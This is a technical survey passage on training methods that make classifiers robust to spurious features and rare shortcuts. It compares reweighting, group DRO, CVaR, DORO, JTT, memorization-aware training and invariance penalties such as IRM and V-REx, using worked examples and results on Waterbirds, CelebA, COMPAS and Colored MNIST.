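$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_i q_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i .$$

Every step adds some multiple of each training input to the model's parameters. The total change in the parameters is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs, however the example weights change during training, and exactly one such sum fits all the labels.

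For example, suppose the parameters start at zero and the two training inputs are $x_1 = (1,0,1)$ with label 3 and $x_2 = (0,1,1)$ with label 0. The final parameters must have the form $a x_1 + b x_2$. Fitting the labels requires $2a+b=3$ and $a+2b=0$, so $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $\theta=(2,-1,1)$. The parameters $(3,0,0)$ also fit both labels. They would be the true predictor if the true label were three times the first feature, but training from zero cannot reach them under any reweighting of the two examples.

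Zhai and colleagues also prove that the training loss goes to zero if the step size is small and each example's weight settles at a positive value. They checked this with six MNIST images, five zeros and a one. A linear model ended up with the same parameters under ERM, fixed weights and group DRO.

They extend the result to fully connected networks that are wide enough to behave almost like linear models throughout training. The gap between these networks' outputs and ERM's on any new input shrinks to zero as the width grows. For classification with the log loss, they show that a reweighted linear model approaches the max-margin classifier. They have no matching result for unregularized networks, because the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation fails.

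The theorems don't fully cover CVaR. It gives zero weight to examples outside the tail, so its weights may not converge to positive values. The proof for linear regression still works whenever the training loss reaches zero, because it doesn't depend on the values of the weights. The classification theorem doesn't apply directly, but the earlier comparison between the objectives and the highest loss suggests that CVaR has the same max-margin limit.

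A more general limitation is that very wide networks of this kind hardly change their internal features during training, whereas practical networks do change theirs. The theorems also assume that training continues indefinitely.

### How strong regularization must be

An $\ell_2$ penalty makes the solution depend on the weights again only if it keeps the network from fitting its training data. For regression with a very wide network, Zhai and colleagues show that if the regularized training loss falls below $\epsilon$, the outputs differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. A penalty that barely affects training performance therefore can't change the outputs much. In the experiment with six images, all three methods still reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1, but they reached different parameters with a penalty of 10, which kept the training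 loss above zero.

For classification, the guarantee is much looser. The regularized network is guaranteed to agree with the max-margin classifier only where that classifier's output exceeds a multiple of $1/\sqrt{-\ln 2\epsilon}$. This threshold falls slowly, dropping by only about half when the training loss goes from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-8}$, so networks trained with different objectives can still differ even at tiny losses. This may partly explain why group DRO still helped on Waterbirds under standard training.

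In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, the penalty also had to be strong. With 10,000 random features on Waterbirds, reweighting did best when the penalty was strong enough to prevent the model from fitting all the data. On CelebA, a penalty 1,000 times the default improved the large reweighted networks, but a small network still had the lowest worst-group error. Models trained on the reduced data did well at most penalty strengths, as expected if the bias towards memorizing few examples already favors the true features in that data.

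### Stopping early or changing the loss

The weights can also matter if training stops before their effect fades. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. With equal weights, the network separated the common digits from each other by step 40 and from the rare ones by step 150, but it didn't separate the two rare digits from each other until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70.

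Their theory describes a simplified network in which each example's internal features can take any value. This network learns to distinguish common classes about $\sqrt{R}$ times faster than rare ones, where $R$ is the ratio of class sizes, so with $R=10$ the rare classes take roughly three times as long. Weighting classes by the inverse square root of their size removes most of this delay, but the final outputs are the same with or without the weights. The theory leaves out the input images, so it can't show whether faster learning on the rare classes comes from true features or rare shortcuts.

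Wang and colleagues change the loss instead. They argue that reweighting fails because the log loss falls exponentially as the margin $z$ grows. Their replacement falls like $1/z^a$ for some positive $a$. Doubling every margin then divides every loss by the same factor, $2^a$, as in case C, so the weights keep their effect.

*General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) shows that in linear models with many more features than examples, giving an example a weight $w$ multiplies its final margin by about $w^{1/(a+2)}$. For the waterbirds on land, with $w=86$ and $a=1$, this is a factor of 4.4, and it doesn't fade as training continues.

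Wang and colleagues prove that this can improve test accuracy when one class is much more common than the other. For $a=1$, they weight the rare class by roughly the cube of the ratio of class sizes. The exponent of one third turns that cube back into the ratio, so a few examples with large margins can influence the classifier as much as many examples with small ones. In their setting, the test error then goes to zero as the sample grows, while the max-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth. In experiments with neural networks on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, the new loss gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than the reweighted log loss.

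For rare shortcuts, the drawback of such a loss is that it would preserve the extra weight on hard carriers as well as on counterexamples. A network could reach the larger margins by relying more on the stamp. Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

### CVaR in VGG16 and ResNet-18

In *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019), Curi, Jegelka and colleagues compared CVaR with ERM on two image classifiers. Ordinary CVaR training is unstable because it puts all the weight in each small batch on a few examples. Their method, Ada-CVaR, starts by sampling all examples equally and gradually samples high-loss examples more often.

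On the standard CIFAR-10 data, Ada-CVaR matched ERM's 94% test accuracy, while ordinary CVaR training reached only 59%. Ordinary CVaR training still had the lowest CVaR on the test images, at 2.02 against 2.49 for ERM, because its predictions were close to uniform. A network that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would have a CVaR of 2.30, which is also lower than ERM's. A low CVaR can therefore come from low confidence rather than better features.

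Curi and colleagues then removed training images so that some classes were much rarer than others, left the test set unchanged, and trained with $\alpha = 0.1$. Ada-CVaR was clearly more accurate than ERM with VGG16, but the two methods had similar accuracy with ResNet-18. Curi and colleagues suggest that a high-capacity network can fit the training data perfectly, in which case the average loss and CVaR are both zero.

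This result fits the theory, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause because the two networks differ in architecture. ResNet-18 has fewer parameters than VGG16, so the relevant property would have to be how easily a network fits the data rather than its size. The experiment also changed only the class frequencies. It shows that CVaR's benefit can nearly disappear in one network and persist in another, but it doesn't show which features either network used.

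### When memorization helps and when it harms

Feldman (2020) argued that preventing large networks from memorizing rare examples can reduce accuracy when a population contains many rare subtypes. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) cites his work, and a follow-up with Zhang, as evidence that memorization improves performance on the tail of a distribution, especially on test images that resemble a particular training image.

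Suppose 1,000 rare varieties of bird each make up one image in 10,000, and the training set has 10,000 images. About 368 of the varieties will appear in it exactly once, and together they account for 3.7% of new images. If no general rule gives their labels, a network can classify these new images correctly only by memorizing the single example of each variety. It can't distinguish such an example from a mislabelled one, but memorizing a mislabelled example does little damage if few new images resemble it.

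It also matters whether the network remembers the bird's plumage or a stamp in the corner of the image, because only the plumage helps it recognize the next bird of that variety.

Bayat and colleagues argue that a common spurious feature is harmful when combined with memorization. In their simulation, the spurious feature matches the label in 90% of the training examples and is five times as strong as the true feature, so a network learns it sooner. When the examples have no unique details, the network has to use the true feature to fit the remaining 10%, and it does well on new data. When the researchers add such details, the network memorizes the exceptions instead, which brings the training loss to zero and leaves no training signal for learning the true feature.

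They prove a version of this for a linear model with very weak regularization and a growing training set. When the examples have no example-specific details, the model's accuracy on new data approaches 100%. When they have enough of these details and the spurious feature is strong enough, the model's answers on new data almost always follow the spurious feature. The true feature here is reliable but slow to learn, whereas in Sagawa and colleagues' model it was noisy, so either property can lead a model to rely on the spurious feature.

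*Memorization-aware training* (MAT) uses predictions on held-out examples to counter this. It has three steps:

1. Train two networks on random halves of the data, in a way that encourages them to rely on shortcuts, and have each predict the labels of the half it didn't see.
2. Use the record of their mistakes to turn these predictions into calibrated probabilities.
3. Train the final network after adding the logarithm of each held-out probability to its output for that class.

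Suppose the held-out networks give any bird on land a 95% probability of being a landbird. If the bird is a landbird, the addition already provides 95% confidence in the right answer, so the final network gains little by learning the background. If it is a waterbird, the addition favors the wrong answer by odds of 19 to 1. To reach 95% confidence in "waterbird" during training, the final network must then favor it by 361 to 1 on its own, instead of the usual 19 to 1.

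Bayat and colleagues compared worst-group test accuracy on the three datasets from the group DRO experiments and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. Group DRO used group labels in both the training and validation data. The methods in the ERM and first MAT columns used them only in the validation data, to choose between models.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | MAT | MAT, no group labels |
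|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.5 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 88.3 | 90.5 | 89.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 69.5 | 73.8 | 74.0 | 68.1 |

MAT roughly matches group DRO with much less information, although on CivilComments it loses most of its advantage without any group labels. Two other methods that used the same validation labels did slightly better on Waterbirds, at 90.4% and 90.5%.

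Bayat and colleagues also estimated the self-influence of each Waterbirds image, a quantity that Hartley and Tsaftaris measured too. Self-influence was higher for the minority groups under ERM, but lower overall and similar across groups under MAT, which supports their claim that MAT reduces memorization.

The method probably still depends on early stopping, which Bayat and colleagues used. At large margins, adding a fixed $\ln 19$ (about 2.9) has the same effect as a weight of 19, and its influence fades in the same way. Wang and colleagues object to earlier methods that add a correction to a network's outputs for this reason.

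MAT's effect on a rare shortcut would depend on how the carriers are split between the two halves. If the only carrier is a hard image, the network that predicts its label was trained without the stamp and will probably be wrong. MAT then requires the final network to be more confident on that image, and the final network could get that confidence from the stamp. With three carriers, each has a 75% chance that at least one of the others is in the opposite half. The held-out network may then have learned the stamp, and its correct prediction would reduce the pressure on the final network to learn it too.

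## Training on the worst losses without group labels

CVaR and χ²-DRO use only the loss on each training example, so one can apply them even when nobody has labelled the groups or suspects a shortcut. The drawback is that both objectives treat a mislabelled photograph and a waterbird on land alike when the two have the same loss.

*Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration* (Holland and Hamada, 2024) describes two opposite traditions for dealing with hard examples. Classical robust statistics treats them as anomalies and reduces their influence, while research on fairness and worst-case guarantees increases it. Hard examples should have less influence if they are outliers and more if they are counterexamples.

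### Unstable accuracy on COMPAS

In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues trained a small network on 5,049 COMPAS records with ERM, CVaR and χ²-DRO. They measured average accuracy and accuracy on the worst of four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Both tail-focused methods did worse than ERM on both measures, and their test accuracy swung from one epoch to the next.

To find out whether outliers were responsible, the researchers trained a network with ERM, removed the 200 records with the highest losses, and repeated the process on the rest. After five rounds they had removed 1,000 records. CVaR and χ²-DRO performed well and were stable on the remaining 4,049. When the researchers then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM was hardly affected, but both tail-focused methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

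The experiment shows that high-loss records cause the problem, but it doesn't show that those records are errors. Reoffending is hard to predict from a few facts about a person, and ERM gets only 69% of the test records right, so the fifth of the data with the highest losses probably includes many correct records of people who did something unexpected.

Ordinary unpredictability could even explain the whole pattern. Suppose a network is equally uncertain about every record and its best guess is wrong 31% of the time. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the value Zhai and colleagues used for CVaR in their main COMPAS results, the wrong guesses make up 62% of the tail. Raising the network's confidence therefore increases CVaR, which is lowest when the network gives both labels a probability of 50%. Near that point, a tiny change in the network can reverse many predictions.

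If the 1,000 removed records were all wrong guesses, wrong guesses fall to about 14% of the data, or 28% of the tail. The best confidence is then 72%, well away from a tie. Flipping 20% of the labels raises wrong guesses to about 57% of the tail, which brings the tie back. This would also explain why the training and test losses fell steadily while accuracy jumped around.

That calculation involves no spurious features. Alternatively, the network may have fitted the high-loss records using accidental features, which then misled it on new ones. Zhai and colleagues measured only losses and accuracy, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. One could test this by adding an irrelevant feature to a few of the mislabelled records and then measuring a spurious score, as in the experiments with planted patterns.

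### Dropping the highest losses

Their remedy, *distributional and outlier robust optimization* (DORO), ignores the very highest losses and concentrates on the ones just below. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of $n$ examples, compute their losses and sort them from highest to lowest.
2. Drop the top fraction $\varepsilon$, rounded down to a whole number of examples.
3. Compute CVaR or χ²-DRO on the rest, by finding the threshold $\eta$ that minimizes the objective.
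4. Adjust the network by one step to lower that value.

For the ten losses from the first section, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is 1.7. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, DORO drops the loss of 2.0 and averages over the worst fifth of the other nine, which is 1.8 examples. The result is $(1.4 + 0.8 \times 0.4)/1.8$, or about 0.96. The example with a loss of 1.4 now has the most influence.

DORO sorts the examples again in every batch, so an example dropped from one batch can be kept in a later one. On CelebA, the best setting for CVaR-DORO was $\varepsilon = 0.005$ with batches of 400, which drops two photographs from each batch. On CivilComments it was 0.01 with batches of 128, which drops one comment, and on COMPAS it was 0.2 with batches of 128, which drops 25 records.

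The next table gives test accuracy in percent. CelebA and CivilComments have 16 overlapping groups each in this study.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | CVaR | CVaR-DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | worst group | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CelebA | average | 95.0 | 82.8 | 92.9 |
| CivilComments | worst group | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |
| CivilComments | average | 92.0 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| COMPAS | worst group | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
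| COMPAS | average | 69.3 | 68.5 | 69.4 |

CVaR helps the worst group only on CelebA, where it lowers average accuracy by 12 points. DORO recovers most of that loss and raises worst-group accuracy further, but worst-group accuracy stays well below what group DRO, which uses group labels, reaches on blond men. The differences on COMPAS are under one point, and on CivilComments the confidence intervals of ERM and CVaR-DORO overlap.

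The CelebA row compares CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ with CVaR-DORO at $\alpha = 0.2$, because the researchers tuned each method separately. With both at 0.2, plain CVaR reached only 49.9% on the worst group, so dropping two photographs per batch raised worst-group accuracy by 22 points. The same change raised it by only two points for χ²-DRO at the same settings, from 63.4% to 65.4%. If outliers were the main obstacle on CelebA, one would expect χ²-DRO to benefit at least as much, since it can put even more weight on them.

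Training also remained unstable. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy on CelebA across passes was 21 points under CVaR and 17 under CVaR-DORO, compared with 9 under ERM. It therefore matters a lot which pass is kept. Zhai and colleagues chose the pass using group labels in the validation set, and also tried choosing without those labels. These are the resulting worst-group accuracies on CelebA, with $\alpha = 0.2$ for the tail-focused methods.

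| Training method | Chosen with group labels | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by lowest CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 |
| χ²-DRO | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 |
| χ²-DORO | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

Without group labels, ERM beats DRO under every selection rule the paper tests. The paper argues that this shows a need for better selection rules rather than a failure of DRO. But ERM would have been the better choice here for someone who doesn't know the shortcut, which is the situation these methods are meant for.

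### Which examples trimming discards

Blond men, the smallest group in CelebA, make up 0.85% of the training photographs. DORO performs best on this dataset when it drops 0.5% of each batch for CVaR and 1% for χ²-DRO. A batch of 400 contains 3.4 blond men on average, so dropping two photographs for CVaR could discard 59% of them, and dropping four for χ²-DRO could discard them all.

The actual number depends on how the network's losses on misclassified blond men compare with its losses on other errors. A network with ERM's accuracy misclassifies about 20 photographs in a batch of 400, and only one or two of them are of blond men. If all errors had similar losses, dropping two photographs would remove about 5% of the blond men. But a network that uses gender as a shortcut probably assigns a very low probability to a man being blond, so its losses on blond men would be closer to the top. Zhai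 and colleagues don't report which photographs DORO dropped.

When they increased $\varepsilon$ on CelebA at $\alpha = 0.2$, worst-group accuracy rose until $\varepsilon$ reached 0.005 and then fell. From this they conjecture that about 0.5% of the dataset consists of outliers. But the same curve would appear if larger values of $\varepsilon$ began to discard minority-group examples.

In the worked example, ordinary CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ selects the true predictor over the common shortcut in case A, but selects the rare shortcut in case B. Trimming between about 0.3% and 3% of the examples makes it select the true predictor in both cases. This works because case B has 1% carriers while case A has 5% counterexamples, so trimming can remove most of the carriers and still leave plenty of counterexamples.

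Now suppose the counterexamples make up 0.85% of the data, as blond men do in CelebA, and we set $\alpha$ to 0.85% so that CVaR's guarantee covers them. DORO then has to drop more than 0.97% of the examples to reject the rare shortcut but less than 0.76% to reject the common one, so no value of $\varepsilon$ rejects both.

The theory for DORO runs into the same limit. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss on clean data is at most the larger of two quantities, three times the DORO objective and

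$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}} ,$$

where $\sigma$ is an upper bound on the root-mean-square loss. With CelebA's smallest group and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the second quantity is about $25\sigma$. Yet a group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data can never have an average loss above $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, whatever the training method, and that is only about $11\sigma$. The theorem improves on this trivial limit only when $\varepsilon$ is less than roughly a ninth of the smallest group's share.

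A better algorithm couldn't remove the difficulty, as Zhai and colleagues show with two predictors much like those in the worked example. One has zero loss on 99% of the examples and a loss of 2 on the other 1%, and the other has a loss of 0.1 on every example. If the 1% are genuine, the first predictor has a CVaR of 0.2 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and the second has a CVaR of 0.1, so the second is better. If the 1% are outliers, the first is better because it has zero loss on the clean data. The training data are identical in both situations, so whichever predictor a method selects will be worse than the other by 0.1 in one of the two situations. To do better, the method needs information beyond the losses, such as a second label for the doubtful examples.

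### When DRO reduces to ERM

Some researchers doubt that these objectives would help classifiers much, even on clean data. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) study DRO with f-divergences, a family that includes χ²-DRO, and conclude that it tends to fit the training distribution just as ERM does.

Like CVaR, the other objectives in this family depend only on the overall error rate if a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0. For χ²-DRO at $\alpha = 0.2$, an error rate $p$ becomes $p + 4\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, capped at 1. An error rate of 1% becomes 41%, 5% becomes 92%, and anything above about 5.9% becomes 100%. A classifier that gets an entire 5% minority wrong therefore has the same score as one that spreads the same number of errors over everyone. This is why Zhai and colleagues found it so difficult to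 choose a model without group labels. As they point out, no selection rule can be provably better than average accuracy without assumptions about the groups.

The second part covers common training losses, including the log loss, for a model that can represent any function and has unlimited data. In this setting, at least one solution to the DRO problem gives every input its most common label in the training distribution, as ERM would. Suppose some inputs have label A 70% of the time and label B otherwise. Reweighting increases B's weight relative to A's only while B has the higher loss, which happens when the model scores A higher. It can therefore make the two scores equal but can't make B's higher, as in the COMPAS calculation above.

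The third part applies to real models with a single numerical output, including neural networks for two classes. Hu and colleagues show that any point where DRO training can settle is also a point where ERM training can settle if the loss $\ell$ is replaced with a *steeper* one. A steeper loss multiplies the original slope by a factor that never falls as the loss rises, which gives high-loss examples more influence on the model. For χ²-DRO, the steeper loss is proportional to $\max(\ell - \eta, 0)^2$. Under a mild condition, minimizing the steeper loss is still a sound way to find the classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution. Hu and colleagues conclude that the steeper loss does more harm than good in classification because it increases sensitivity to outliers.

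That conclusion seems too strong for the shortcuts in this report. ERM with a steeper loss need not select the same predictor as ERM with the original one. In case A, CVaR rejects a common shortcut that ERM selects. A steeper loss can also reverse the ranking, because it gives more weight to the loss of 2.0 on the counterexamples. The two objectives agree when a model is flexible enough to give each kind of input its own best label. If the background is much easier to learn than the bird, a network may never learn to do this. Still, the argument explains why unrestricted reweighting helps less than one might hope. Hu and colleagues address this by allowing only reweightings that fit an assumed structure in the shift.

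### Extra weight for early errors

*Just Train Twice* (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, also gives extra weight to hard examples, but it chooses them only once:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of passes, and collect every training example it misclassifies.
2. Train a second network with ERM, repeating each collected example a fixed number of times in every pass.

Training of the first network has to stop early, while the network still makes errors, but not so early that those errors are uninformative. On Waterbirds, the method worked best when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data.

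The worst-group test accuracies, in percent, show a clear advantage over CVaR.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 75.9 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 64.4 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 68.0 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 60.5 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Average accuracy on CelebA falls from 95.6% under ERM to 88.0% under JTT and 82.5% under CVaR.

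Liu and colleagues used the group labels, which JTT does not train on, to check which examples each method emphasized. On Waterbirds, the errors of JTT's first network included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and this group made up 19% of the errors. Under CVaR, the group's share of the tail varied between 1% and 10%, and at some points the tail contained only 20% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the tail in CVaR's best setting was so small that it contained only 13% of the blond men, compared with nearly 95% for JTT.

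Keeping the error set fixed seems to matter. Collecting the errors again every 10 or 20 passes, which makes JTT more like CVaR, lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 77.1% and 72.1%, respectively. Updating the set every 50 passes gave 88.6%.

In another test of what the second network learns, Liu and colleagues replaced every collected example with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The benefit evidently comes from the mix of groups in the collected set. Giving extra weight to the hardest individual examples, which would include outliers and hard carriers, added almost nothing.

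JTT could still adopt a rare shortcut. In case B, the first network would use the true features and misclassify the 1% of hard or mislabelled carriers. If each of these counts more than about 3.5 times when training the second network, the spurious predictor has the lower weighted loss. In case A, each counterexample must count at least 2.2 times for the true predictor to have the lower weighted loss. The workable range in this example is therefore fairly narrow, from about 2.2 to 3.5, and the right value depends on losses that nobody knows in advance.

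Like DORO, JTT relies on group labels for tuning. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both below the ERM figures in the table. But a small labelled set may be enough. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, about 120 images, JTT still reached 86.9%, but with half as many images it reached only 76.0%.

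*Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces MAPLE, a later method that learns the weights. MAPLE alternates between training a network on weighted examples and adjusting the weights to lower a robust objective, such as CVaR, on held-out data. The paper reports that MAPLE achieves higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than group DRO, without group labels in the training set. Using held-out data might also protect against a rare shortcut. If every carrier is in the training half, learning the shortcut doesn't reduce held-out losses, so adjusting the weights to lower those losses doesn't favor it. This protection disappears if both halves contain carriers.

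### Corrupted data and small tails

Recent theory addresses contaminated training data and unstable training, the two problems that the DORO experiments raised. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, treat corruption of the training data and later changes in the population as separate problems. Their adversary may inspect the clean sample and replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it with arbitrary data. The learner must then do well on distributions near the clean one, not near the corrupted one.

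CVaR and related objectives can amplify the effect of outliers, so one method instead uses a Wasserstein ball, which contains distributions over slightly altered inputs. For models that apply a suitable convex loss to a weighted sum of the features, this version of DRO reduces to ERM plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Training still requires averages over the clean inputs, which the learner can't compute directly, so the algorithm estimates them with methods from robust statistics that limit the influence of any small set of unusual points. The resulting error bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of corrupted data, so reducing corruption from 1% to 0.25% halves the bound.

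The penalty on the weights should also discourage reliance on a rare feature, much as weight decay did with the planted patterns. But the guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, and it doesn't resolve the dilemma over minorities. An adversary allowed to replace 1% of the data could insert a group of that size that looks entirely natural, so the algorithm isn't guaranteed to fit a genuine group that small.

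Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, examine what happens when the tail contains few examples. They construct two predictors, one of which has a strictly lower CVaR on the whole population. For some random training sets of $n$ examples, however, adding or removing a single example can change which predictor has the lower CVaR on the training set. The probability of drawing such a training set is at least of order $n^{1-p}/(\log n)^2$, where $p$, between 1 and 2, describes how quickly extreme losses become rare.

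This probability can be tiny. With $p = 1.5$ and 10,000 examples, the expression is about 0.0001, ignoring an unknown constant. The construction also requires losses with infinite variance, and Mulumudi and colleagues don't test it on real data. Their general finding that CVaR's sensitivity to contamination grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$ matters more here. The same factor decides between the predictors in the worked example.

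A single example can determine which predictor training selects, even when losses are modest. With the photographer's stamp, the spurious predictor has the lower average loss once hard examples with the stamp make up more than about 3.4% of the examples averaged by the objective. CVaR averages only over the tail, so one such example is enough when the tail holds fewer than 29 examples.

Tails this small are common in practice because most methods compute CVaR within each batch. Protecting CelebA's blond men would require $\alpha = 0.0085$, which leaves three or four photographs in the tail of a batch of 400. The values that worked best for Zhai and colleagues, between 0.1 and 0.25, put 40 to 100 photographs in the tail, but at those values CVaR no longer guarantees anything about the blond men.

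## Penalties across environments when one environment is rare

Data from several environments contain information that the losses on individual examples don't. A feature that predicts the label well in one hospital and badly in another is probably spuriously correlated with it, while a feature that determines the label should predict it similarly well in both. Developers usually lose this information by shuffling all their data together before training.

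### Invariant risk minimization and V-REx

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) treat a network as a representation $\Phi$, which computes features, followed by a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Their method, *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), minimizes the total loss over all environments while requiring the same $w$ to be the best possible classifier on top of $\Phi$ in each environment separately.

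That condition is hard to enforce exactly, because checking it means solving a separate training problem for every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

$$J_{\text{IRM}} = \sum_{e} R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \sum_e \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 .$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network's output, $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies the output. If moving $w$ away from 1 would lower the loss in some environment, the network is overconfident or underconfident there, and the penalty is positive.

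V-REx, from Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, is simpler. It applies a variance penalty to the average losses of the $m$ environments instead of the losses of single examples:

$$J_{\text{V-REx}} = \sum_{e} R_e + \beta\, \text{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m) .$$

MM-REx is a worst-case version of REx that works like group DRO over environments, except that the weights may be negative as long as they sum to 1.

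### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test IRM. They made it from the MNIST digits as follows:

1. Give digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%.
3. Colour the digit red or green, so that red usually goes with label 1 and green with label 0. The colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

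A network that uses only the digit's shape can be right 75% of the time in both training and the test, while one that uses only the colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. The table gives percentage accuracies from Krueger and colleagues, who used the same settings as Arjovsky and colleagues.

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO over environments | 88.9 | 22.3 |
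| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Group DRO fails because colour predicts the label better than shape even in the worse training environment. A colour rule with 85% confidence has a log loss of 0.34 in one environment and 0.51 in the other, while a shape rule with 75% confidence has a loss of 0.56 in both, so every weighted average of the two environments favours colour. Colour predicts the wrong label for about 15% of the training images, but each environment mixes these images with the majority, much as the badly drawn CelebA groups did. Group DRO could use them if somebody labelled the colours.

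Large enough penalties reverse the choice between these two rules. V-REx selects shape when $\beta$ exceeds about 37, and IRMv1 does so when $\lambda$ exceeds about 19. Comparing environments can help where averaging can't because it allows negative weights. For example, a weight of 8 on the 80% environment and −7 on the 90% environment gives a colour that matches the label $8 \times 0.8 - 7 \times 0.9 = 0.1$ of the time, the same rate as in the test environment.

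When the easier environment has a negative weight, training can improve the objective by raising the loss there. This is how the network stops relying on colour, although the same effect is a flaw in a plain variance penalty over examples.

### Objections to invariance penalties

The good results on Colored MNIST depend on how researchers choose the settings. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021) reports that the IRM settings came from a random search over 50 trials, which selected a penalty weight of about 91,000, applied after a 190-step warm-up. Krueger and colleagues note that some of the accuracies in their comparison came from tuning on the test set. Tuning on held-out data from the training environments would favour a colour classifier with 85% accuracy over a shape classifier with 75%.

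Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of datasets, to compare such methods fairly, and found that none reliably beat ERM. When Krueger and colleagues chose settings using only the training environments, ERM, IRM and V-REx scored within 1.4 points of each other on each of the four DomainBed datasets they tried, including Colored MNIST. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) similarly reports that all the methods it compares perform about equally well on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, after proper tuning.

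Arjovsky and colleagues partly anticipated this. When people label images by looking at them, the relation between image and label is much the same everywhere, so ERM has a good chance of succeeding. They expected IRM to help more when the label comes from somewhere else, as when a network predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. That could explain the weak gains on photographs, but not the result on Colored MNIST, where the problem seems to be how settings are chosen.

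Another objection is that the theory requires many environments. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in training carries over to new environments if there are roughly $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently varied training environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the rank of the representation (the number of independent features it keeps). With $d = 100$ and $r = 10$, that means 100 environments. The theorem for V-REx requires three separate interventions on every input variable. Arjovsky and colleagues reply that two environments were enough in their Colored MNIST experiments, but they have no proof for nonlinear models.

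*Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) objects that V-REx lacks theoretical support and proposes a slightly different penalty with a rule for setting its strength. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) adds that V-REx's ability to extrapolate depends on how diverse the training environments are.

IRM also fails on some close variants of its own test. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swaps the roles of shape and colour, so that colour is the reliable feature, and finds that IRMv1's failures become easier to see. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), each label had two colours, and the environments differed in how often each colour appeared. IRM did no better than ERM, even with the original code. If the two labels never shared a colour, colour would have predicted the label perfectly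 in every environment, so comparing environments would have given no reason to reject it.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* instead criticises invariant predictors for discarding useful information. In the Colored MNIST test environment, reversing the colour rule learned in training gives 90% accuracy. The paper's method uses a shape classifier's predictions on unlabelled test images to learn how colour relates to the label there. Suppose 90% of green test digits have label 1. A shape classifier that is right 75% of the time will give label 1 to 70% of them ($0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25$). Since the classifier's error rate is known, the method can recover the 90% from the 70%. The method raised test accuracy to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labelled test data. It requires shape and colour to be independent given the label.

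### Rare carriers in one environment

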